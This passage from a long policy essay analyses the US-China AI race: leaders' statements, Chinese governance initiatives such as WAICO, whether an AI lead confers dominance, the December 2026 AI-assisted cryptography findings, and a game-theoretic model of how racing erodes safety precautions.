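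The country in the lead also has the most to lose from a limit that treats everyone alike. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values winning at 10, losing at −10 and an agreement that both sides keep at 0. With even odds of winning, racing is worth 0 on average, and the slightest extra danger makes the agreement the better choice. With an 80 percent chance of winning, racing is worth 6. If racing could also cause a catastrophe, which the government values at −50, the agreement is better only when the probability of catastrophe exceeds about 11 percent. If there is also a one-in-five chance that the rival cheats and wins, the agreement is worth −2, and that threshold rises to about 14 percent.

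Trump's position is consistent with his beliefs that the United States leads by a lot, that AI is almost completely good and that Chinese companies work without controls. Anyone who accepts all three should refuse a treaty. But by the same reasoning, someone who puts the danger from AI at 20 percent and keeps the other two estimates should favour signing one, even allowing for cheating.

Another argument against limits is economic. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, cites estimates that AI data centres account for nearly three-quarters of current economic growth. It argues that a "safety" mindset could endanger trillions of dollars of investment in the near term and tens of trillions in later gains. These figures are rough. The argument would still hold if China kept every promise, so better inspections would not answer it. A government that fears for its growth may reject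 even a perfectly verified limit, and talk of a race would then explain only part of its refusal.

### The American critics

Some critics dispute what the administration assumes about China. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin says the claim that China would keep going and win if America slowed down is "complete BS" and one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries. If he is right, the two countries are closer to a trust game than American officials think, and each may be racing because it has misjudged the other. He may be wrong about what China would do once it saw a chance to lead. His view is untested because the United States has never offered to slow down if China does the same.

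Others accept the rivalry and still want common rules. In May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that AI went beyond ordinary trade issues and proposed a global system of governance that could include China, Axios reported. Employees of AI companies issued a public statement in July, and Amodei titled his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Pacing would leave the United States in front while buying time for safety work, so a government that cares about the lead could accept it more readily than a moratorium.

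The administration's supporters distrust such appeals. Heritage points out that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought AI was moving too fast, and that Anthropic then sped things up and recently took the lead. In Paris, Vance had already warned that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents". Leading companies may well like rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. But a limit on the most advanced systems would fall first on Anthropic, OpenAI and the few others that build them, so self-interest is a poor explanation of why their leaders asked for this particular rule. They have also not slowed down on their own, but companies that fear being overtaken would keep going whether or not they meant what they said. The same fear explains why they appealed to a government that can restrain all the American developers at once, though restraining the Chinese ones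 would take an agreement with Beijing.

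## Chinese leaders: strategic technology and calls for shared rules

### The 2017 plan and the Politburo sessions

On 20 July 2017, six weeks before Putin's lesson in Yaroslavl, China's cabinet, the State Council, released a plan to lead the world in AI. DigiChina, a Stanford University project, published an English version, *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017). Under the plan, China should keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead in some technologies by 2025. By 2030 it should be "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

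The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted a "first-mover advantage" for China. It argued that the major developed countries already treated AI as a matter of national security, so China had to do the same. It also admitted that China was behind, with few original results in basic theory and a shortage of high-end chips and first-rate researchers.

Xi Jinping has since devoted two study sessions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, to AI. At the first, in October 2018, he called it an "important strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global scientific competition, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018). He said AI was already affecting "the structure of international politics and economics". He also spoke of a "lead goose" effect, in which AI, rather than China, leads and other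 technologies follow.

At the second session, in April 2025, Xi explained what China must do to "win superiority in the field of AI", the phrase from the session that foreigners quote most. This wording comes from *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The newsletter Sinocism translates it as "gain the advantage" instead. The Chinese word, *youshi*, can mean either. "Superiority" sounds like a position above every other country, while an advantage can be limited to one field, such as robots, without extending to another, such as chips.

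"Controllable" is even harder to translate because Xi uses it in two senses. When he asks for "autonomously controllable" chips and software, he means that they should not depend on foreigners, as DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* explains. When he discusses risk and asks for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable, he seems to mean that it should do what people intend. "Safe" is also ambiguous, since the same Chinese word means "secure". A Chinese call for controllable AI may therefore be about American sanctions rather than machines escaping human control.

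### Has a Chinese leader made the dominance claim?

Xi has said that AI affects how states rank and that China should be at the front, but not that the leading country will gain lasting power over the rest. None of these texts contains anything like Putin's claim. State media publish only summaries of Politburo sessions, so Xi may have gone further in private.

Observers tend to describe Xi's aims for AI in stronger terms than he does. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing for DigiChina, summed up the 2025 session as "game on for AI supremacy". *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW, described Xi's AI diplomacy as a challenge to American dominance. These are interpretations, and Xi used neither phrase.

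Chinese officials talk about dominance as something the United States wants. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* notes that Beijing describes American controls on chips and models as an attempt to keep "technological hegemony". A year after Li's warning, Xi said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". These statements imply that one country could gain too much power through AI, which is most of the claim that AI brings world dominance. A government that believes this has a reason to fear losing the AI race, even if it has no ambition to dominate.

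### A new organisation in Shanghai

Li gave his warning at the yearly World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), the government's plan from the same conference, calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind".

Chinese leaders talk about common benefit at home as well as abroad, alongside their calls for self-reliance. Three months earlier, Xi had told the Politburo that AI could be an international public good. The two ideas are broadly compatible, because self-reliance concerns what China needs from other countries, chiefly chips and basic software, while common benefit concerns what other countries can get from China. If both policies succeeded, China would not depend on other countries but many would depend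 on it, which is much the same outcome the US government wants from its own AI exports.

Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). By August WAICO had 37 members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards. The list does not include the United States, India, Japan or any European Union country.

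WAICO's council makes decisions and its secretariat carries them out. SESEC lists WAICO's priorities as training and technology for developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with users, and support for the United Nations. None of these would restrict what members may build. The organisation also promises to respect national sovereignty, so it is unlikely to run inspections. It could eventually produce shared testing standards, but it is far from imposing a cap or a moratorium.

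### "Always under human control"

Xi attended the conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026, the day after the signing. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he asks governments to set up monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems and to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also calls for constantly refined measures "to forestall loss of control".

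In the official translation, he also asked, "How to get along with thinking machines?" *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a fuller translation edited by Sinocism, has him asking what humans should do "when machines begin to think". This version is closer to the Chinese and describes a change that is just starting, whereas the official one implies that machines already think. Xi did not mention AGI or superintelligence, so neither translation shows how far he expects the change to go.

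On 24 September, Xi told Trump at the White House that the two countries competed in AI but had even more reasons to cooperate, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). The two official English accounts differ slightly. In Xinhua's account, Xi said "the two sides" should maintain human control over AI, which sounds like a joint task. The foreign ministry's version, which Stan (2026) quotes in *‘Always under human control’*, is "AI must be kept under human control", which doesn't specify who is responsible.

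That morning Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi later asked the two governments to prevent misuse together, which did not quite match Trump's description. CBS News reported that the White House also announced that both leaders would now say "super intelligence", but the Chinese accounts of Xi's remarks that day use only "AI".

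Xi repeated the appeal when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. Over four months, Xi had been consistent about the goal but had said very little about how to reach it.

### Why China asks for rules

The rules Xi proposes would hardly slow anyone, which weakens the cynical explanation that China wants rules because it is behind and they would slow whoever is ahead. American companies do still have the strongest models, and Xi told the Politburo in 2025 to "face disparities head-on". But like Putin, he has not called for a cap on the largest systems. In July he asked governments to stop "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a phrase that Chinese diplomats use for measures such as export controls,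 and lifting those controls would speed China up.

China's official view of its own position has also changed. By May 2026 its foreign ministry called China and the United States "two leading AI powers" (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that Chinese leaders treated the safety of the most general models as a distant problem while their own models lagged, and talked about it more as those models approached the frontier, partly because a country that wants to lead must engage with fears that others share. If she is right, China talks about safety because it is catching up, which is nearly the opposite of the cynical explanation.

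There is much better evidence that China wants influence. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news service, wrote that WAICO, which sits outside the UN system, shows Beijing's ambition to lead global AI standards. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China told DigiChina that it gives China a way of "pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack", meaning its chips, models and software. Xi offered inducements in July: 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, and an AI system for weather warnings for 30 countries. Schaefer said that earlier Chinese attempts to found technology bodies have done poorly, and that she wants to see a broader range of members before calling WAICO a success.

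Leaders who want influence can also be afraid, and Xi's warnings about AI have become stronger. In 2018 he spoke of "potential risks", and in 2025 of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, identified the 2025 wording as a first for the Chinese leadership. In January 2026, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, Xi warned the Politburo about future technologies in general. She describes the July speech as his first known mention of loss of control in AI specifically.

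Arcesati is nonetheless unsure that he means the same thing by human control as Western safety researchers do. An essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech said that human control includes people keeping their own judgement and power in a world full of AI. That worry is broader than a superintelligence escaping control, so a treaty against superintelligence would address only part of it.

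When the Politburo discussed control of the internet in November 2025, Xi appeared to regard AI more as a help to the party than as a threat, according to CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025). Concern for political stability might also be expected to make the party cautious, but a leadership that expects AI to strengthen its hold on the country has less reason to slow the technology down.

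Chinese regulation reflects these priorities. Since 2023 the rules for public chatbots have required output to uphold "core socialist values", and since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content. These rules mostly concern the content that systems show the public. Lu says China still imposes only "modest requirements" on the underlying models. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. Such rules would be better evidence of fear than speeches, because they would delay Chinese companies.

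The strongest evidence that Chinese leaders do not acutely fear losing control of AI is that Chinese companies publish so many open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and then run and alter it. The developer cannot take it back. In July Xi still encouraged "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". A government would be unlikely to do that if it thought its companies' models might soon escape control, or if it expected them to give it power over everyone else. The policy makes sense if Beijing thinks today's models are fairly safe and wants foreigners to rely on them.

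China's open release of AI models may not last. Schaefer notes that frontier models are becoming expensive enough to tempt companies to charge for them, and dangerous enough to make release riskier. Arcesati cites media reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to Chinese open models, but she can't tell whether the motive would be safety or keeping know-how from leaking.

### Superintelligence or wide use?

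Researchers who read the same 2025 Politburo summary disagreed about what China was competing for. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded in DigiChina's forum that Beijing thinks it can win through adoption and is not racing towards "elusive" AGI. Her evidence was that the government had spread access to data and compute across the country instead of putting key resources behind a few chosen AGI companies. Helen Toner of CSET noted that the summary did not mention AGI, superintelligence or even large language models. The expert who lectured the Politburo was a computer vision specialist from an older generation of the field.

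Triolo thought Chinese leaders were demanding home-made chips because they probably see falling behind as an existential threat. In his view, they increasingly believe that the United States is racing to AGI to gain a decisive strategic advantage over China and use it. Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, disputed the assumption that the party would never permit a superhuman AI. She thought officials tacitly supported AGI as long as it was useful to the economy and had basic safety mechanisms.

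The government's actions since then mostly support Loke. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for AI Plus, its programme for putting AI to work throughout the economy. It wants uptake of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These targets measure how widely AI is used, not how capable the models are. On 19 November 2026, Xi asked APEC leaders to "encourage the broad application of AI" (*Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026). A day earlier, he had boasted of farm robots, self-driving cars and delivery drones (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, 2026).

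He has an economic reason for this emphasis. In the same speech he said the economy grew 4.6 percent in the first three quarters of 2026, well below the rates of China's boom years, and he wants AI to raise growth. In July he valued the "core smart economy industries" at 1 trillion yuan or more. If he was counting the same industries as the 2017 plan, China has met its 2030 target four years early, but the category may now include more industries.

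China's chip policy also looks more like preparation for a long contest than a sprint. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Beijing accepted weaker chips in the short term so that Washington could not cut off its supply later. A government that expected superintelligence within a year or two, and believed that the first country to build it would dominate the rest, would want every Nvidia chip it could get.

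Some Chinese business leaders, however, are aiming for AGI or beyond. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, says his aim is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. That February, Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Amazon alone spent more than twice that in 2025, but Alibaba's commitment is still large. Data centres that serve factories and hospitals can also train larger models, so China can pursue adoption as a national policy while some of its companies pursue superintelligence. The government could back those companies later if it changed its policy.

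If Loke is right, Chinese leaders could accept a ban on superintelligence projects without giving up much, as long as it didn't restrict ordinary AI or China's exports. They would resist a broader cap that slowed factories and hospitals. If Triolo is right, they have a stronger reason to want a ban, because it would remove the American advantage they fear, but they would also abandon it more quickly if they suspected Washington was cheating.

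## Does leading in AI give a country dominance?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as enough technological and other superiority "to achieve complete world domination". A country could use AI to earn a great deal of money, read its rivals' messages and win battles, and still fall far short of that. There is much better evidence that AI can give a country a useful lead than that it can give a decisive one.

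### How a small lead could become decisive

The argument that leading in AI gives a country dominance starts with AI systems that can do the work of AI researchers. A company could run many copies of them day and night to build better systems, which would do the next round of research faster. This feedback is known as an intelligence explosion. Bostrom argued that its effect on rivals depends on how long it takes compared with the leader's head start. If it takes weeks and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader finishes before the rival begins, but if it takes decades, several projects may go through it at the same time.

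In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner thought automated researchers might fit ten years of progress in algorithms into one year or less. If the leader got that tenfold speed-up seven months before its rival, it would make as much progress in those months as would have taken almost six years at the old pace.

He then turned from software to weapons and compared the advantage to that of the coalition in the Gulf War of 1991, whose military technology was perhaps two or three decades ahead of Iraq's and which won the ground war in about a hundred hours. He expected superintelligence to open a similar or wider gap, with drone swarms, cyberattacks and sensors good enough to find submarines, so that even a nuclear arsenal might not protect the country that was behind. Some official bodies in Washington had similar views. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a congressional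 commission on China recommended in 2024 that the United States set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

Six years is still much less than the gap of two or three decades in the Gulf. For a seven-month head start to produce a gap that large, the speed-up would have to be about 35 to 50 times, or the leader would have to hold its rival back in the meantime. The leader would also have to turn its discoveries into working weapons within those seven months.

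### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The evidence on the first link is mixed. Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and more investment in the organisation.

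Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts can both be true, because AI may do a large share of the work while the remaining problems get harder, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Releases can also speed up while the trend stays steady, if each new model is a smaller step. The October account deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, while the November one is more recent but relies on an executive's judgement of his own products.

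Figures from outside the company look more like the October account. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capability index. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before they answer, the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year. Models without such reasoning gained 6 points a year. That is very fast progress, but an intelligence explosion should make the line curve upwards. The index can't rule one out, because a point near the top may not represent the same amount of ability as one lower down, and a trend can curve after years of being straight.

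### How far behind the followers are

If AI research is not yet self-reinforcing, the size of the lead depends on how quickly others catch up. Epoch AI measures the gap by finding when the leaders reached the level the followers have now. Barry does the same for skill at cyber operations in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka (2026) counts the days open-weight models took to match earlier scores of the best closed models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

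| Followers | Distance behind the leaders | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, on cyber skills | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |

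The United States leads on all of these measures, and every frontier model since 2023 has been American, but its lead is only months. Because anyone can download an open-weight model, these lags apply to nearly every government, not only China's. The cyber lag matters most for security, and it is about twice as long as the general lag Raschka measured in December.

The figures may also understate the American lead. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months, but the gap was also 8 index points, which usually take nearly seven months to gain. More importantly, outsiders can only compare models that companies have released, and the leading American laboratories have stronger ones that they haven't released.

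The United States leads China by much more in compute than in AI capability. In the dataset of AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues published in 2025, it had about five times as much computing power as China. So far this advantage has given it a lead of some months in capability. That lead could grow once AI does most of the research, because the number of automated researchers a country can run depends on its chips. American export controls would then matter more.

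Followers catch up partly by copying. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how a company can pay for access to a better model and train its own on the answers. They also cite Brundage and Werner's argument that extra compute and data bring diminishing returns, so moving the frontier forward takes more resources than reaching it. A state can also steal the model. On a common five-level security scale, AI companies are thought to be at level two or three, and only level five would keep out a determined operation by a major power. A stolen model is of little use without the chips and engineers to run and improve it, but China has both.

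A government could try to close these routes to protect its lead, by keeping its best models off the market and guarding them like weapons. But it would lose the revenue and give up the foreign customers whom the White House wants to win for American AI.

### Nuclear weapons and the pace of adoption

Even a country with a large lead in software may not be able to disarm a nuclear power. Suppose a rival has 1,000 warheads and the leader can destroy 99 percent of them in a surprise attack. The remaining ten could destroy ten cities. To prevent that, the leader would have to find almost every submarine and mobile launcher at the same moment, trust a plan that nobody can rehearse, and stop whatever survived. AI may make such an attack more feasible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that it could reveal the positions of submarines and missiles, and that fast autonomous weapons could knock out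 command systems. They add that even the impression of such an ability could unsettle deterrence, since a state that fears losing its arsenal has a reason to use it early. AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely without making any country dominant.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, doubts that invention decides which countries become powerful. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studied industrial revolutions and found that the countries that spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy gained the most. Before the First World War, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States gained more because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and used machine tools in many industries. In the 1980s, Japan was a leader in electronics, but the United States again gained more because it used computers more widely.

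Ding and Allan Dafoe have applied this to war. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's summary, Ding and Dafoe think advances in AI are unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance, because strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Factories have to build these weapons, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software.

If Ding is right, the American focus on building the best models is partly misplaced, and China's targets for AI use across the economy are a better route to power. In *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Williams (2026) warns that the American focus on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. This is a contest over adoption, in which no country can quickly win everything.

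A good reply to Ding is that AI could ease the shortage of skilled people that slowed adoption in his cases. Those people take decades to train. AI agents can already do much of the work of software engineers, so an economy that can run more of them may not need to wait for a new generation of graduates. Adoption would then follow invention more closely than it did with electricity. But agents don't do construction work or change procurement law, and armies are slow to trust new equipment. A country that leads in adoption may also become very powerful, as Britain did in the nineteenth century, though Britain's rise took decades and its lead ended as its rivals industrialised too.

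### Sabotage and first strikes

Rivals could try to stop a leading country from gaining dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state which saw a competitor nearing superintelligence would wreck the project. It would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Since each major power could do this to the others, none would dare to bid for control. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If it works, countries' fear that the leader in AI will dominate them would lead them to stop any country from becoming dominant.

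Critics think such an arrangement would be unstable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons:

- Better algorithms and chips do not sit in one building, so attacks on large data centres could slow progress for a time but not stop it for good.
- Cyberattacks have rarely done severe, well-aimed damage, even in wars between states that are good at them. If AI projects harden their defences, only missiles will remain as a threat.
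- A government might bomb a data centre in the mistaken belief that its rival was training a dangerous system there.
- The threat deters only if all sides believe that the others see advanced AI as worth fighting over. A government that doesn't believe this will carry on and be surprised.

The last of these is a serious difficulty in 2026. Trump calls AI "almost completely good", and Xi encourages companies to publish their models. Neither has made clear to the other what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that deterrence doesn't have to work for ever. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a delay could be valuable because it would leave more time for safety research and negotiation. They also point out that racing carries its own risk of nuclear escalation, and they can't say which risk is greater.

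The threat of sabotage weakens the claim that a lead in AI brings dominance, because the leader must hide or defend its project as well as finish it. The claim is still dangerous, because a government that takes it seriously has a motive to strike first, whether or not its rival could have achieved dominance.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that, even if no rival interfered, a country could fail to gain a decisive advantage because somebody has to stay in control of the AI. A faster intelligence explosion would widen the gap between countries, but it would also give developers less time to check what they are building, making the leader more likely to lose control. They conclude that a decisive advantage is less likely than supporters of racing assume, though they don't rule it out. Much depends on whether software can keep improving itself without running into limits on chips and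 data.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A recent case shows on a small scale what a lead in AI can bring. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026).

Such cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are easy to create but very hard to solve without a secret key. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always been there. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms affected, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

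The government had already acted on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the United States and protects its secret networks, urged operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption, *Feds* reported (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Britain learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid, and expected its use to remain "the domain of national security", according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The British and American warnings did not concern Anthropic's research, published on 30 November, which described a theoretical attack on the kind of mathematics behind the newer encryption.

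These events support the view that a lead in AI has security value. Whoever learns of such a weakness first can repair its own systems before anyone else knows about the problem, and may be able to read other people's traffic in the meantime. Some of that benefit would last, because new encryption can't protect a message that someone has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and American agencies can store foreign messages too.

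The NSA seems to value this knowledge highly. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused this kind of research at the agency's request. It also says the NSA is considering one rule that would give it the first look at any significant finding and another that would require security clearances for sensitive work. Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) reported that the agency was pushing back on reports that it had requested a pause.

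It is harder to tell how much the AI lead gave the NSA that it lacked before. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Soghoian (2026) asks whether the agency already knew what the models revealed, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. If it did, private companies learned through the models a secret the government had been keeping, and the government's advantage shrank.

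The case also suggests that such leads are short. Anthropic and OpenAI, working separately, both found weaknesses within a few months, so the discovery did not depend on one team or one secret technique. A third company with an equally good model could probably do something similar. However, it is unclear from the statement whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. Both are also American, with similar methods and plenty of chips, so their near-simultaneous success is better evidence about the gap between them than about the gap between the United States and China.

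Chinese models can at least do related work. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a study by researchers in Finland and China, who credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in proposals for new Chinese encryption standards. A model from the start-up Z.ai helped find 56 of the 63. The proposals were experimental, and new designs are usually much easier to break than ones that have survived decades of attack.

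Secrecy may not last long either. Any competent cryptographer could tell from the announcement that there was something to find. Soghoian reports that within days the engineer Filippo Valsorda had inferred from the NSA's list of methods to remove that the target might be a widely used family of 256-bit elliptic curves, and that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier had heard the same about one of these curves from a source he considered reliable. They may be wrong. Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math", and he expects foreign companies to do any research that the US government forbids American companies to do.

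One of the Reuters sources made the same complaint about the race with China, saying the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months when Chinese models were, by some estimates, only 90 days behind. By that reckoning, a pause by American companies alone used up most of their lead.

The weaknesses will probably outlast the lead. Anthropic's reported pause began in October. If it had made its discovery by then and a Chinese laboratory needed seven more months to match it, the Chinese laboratory would catch up in May 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, but American and British authorities are aiming for the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). On those assumptions, the United States would have the secret to itself for a few months. For the next three and a half years,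 both countries could attack any systems that had not yet been repaired. The country that relies most on old computer systems would be most at risk, and it might well be the one that made the discovery.

Every country has the same remedy, post-quantum cryptography, which mathematicians designed to withstand future quantum computers. It rests on different problems that do not share these weaknesses. The American standards are public, and any country can use them or choose its own, as China is doing. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and five other companies backed a faster switch on 2 December. The next day, Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, relayed the companies' statement, including its advice to switch.

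Countries do not need a treaty or inspections for this, because a country that replaces its encryption protects itself whatever others do. It gains more if others do the same, since both ends of a connection have to support the new method, and an American bank has branches and customers abroad. Governments' interests still conflict in one respect, because each would like its rivals to switch slowly so it can keep reading their messages. The US government gave up part of that advantage when it made its warning public, but it could hardly have told every American bank and hospital to hurry without the Chinese government finding out.

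## How a large prize for winning makes a race more dangerous

Developers who expect a lead in AI to bring dominance may become less careful, whether or not they are right. Safety work takes time, and a country that thinks second place is worthless will be tempted to skip some of it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a small mathematical model of this effect, and many later models build on it.

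### The model

Several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability between 0 and some maximum, µ. Each then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. After that, only the winner's precautions matter. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working as intended and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster that hits everyone.

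| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins, and its AI is safe | 1 |
| A rival wins, and the rival's AI is safe | 1 − e |
| Disaster, whoever wins | 0 |

Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. Enmity is the same as the winner's advantage, which is how much better it is to win the race than to lose it if there is no disaster.

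Suppose two countries know each other's capabilities, which are 1.2 for the frontrunner (the country ahead) and 1.0 for the laggard. Suppose first that e is 1. If the frontrunner chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores 0.7. The laggard would get nothing from losing, so it overtakes by setting its own safety just below 0.3, which gives it almost a 30 percent chance of a safe victory. To prevent this, the frontrunner has to cut its safety to 0.2. That raises its score to 1.0, which the laggard can only match by dropping every precaution. The frontrunner then wins, but its safety level of 0.2 leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster.

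Halving e to 0.5 means the laggard gets 0.5 if the frontrunner wins safely. The frontrunner can now choose a safety level of 0.4 without being overtaken. The laggard can expect 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, if it lets the frontrunner win. To overtake, it would have to set its own safety below 0.2 and could expect slightly less than 0.2, so it stays behind. The chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. In general, the frontrunner's safety level in equilibrium is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, it takes full precautions only if e is 0.2 or less.

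In the same example, if the laggard could credibly promise not to overtake, the frontrunner could take every precaution. When e is 0.5, this would raise the frontrunner's expected payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the laggard's from 0.2 to 0.5, so both would want the agreement. When e is 1, as it is for a laggard that fully believes the dominance claim, the laggard gets 0 either way and has no reason to promise anything. It would need an agreement that stopped the frontrunner from winning or gave the laggard a share of the gains.

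In the model, e measures how bad losing is compared with disaster, so fear of the AI itself lowers e. In the invented payoffs used earlier for the American case, winning was worth 10, losing −10 and a catastrophe −50. Losing is 20 points worse than winning and a catastrophe is 60 points worse, so e is one third. If the government thought a catastrophe no worse than losing, e would be 1.

### Knowing how far the rival has got

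Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | e | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

A higher e never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. A higher µ makes the race safer, because capability then decides more of the outcome and a team gains relatively little by taking risks.

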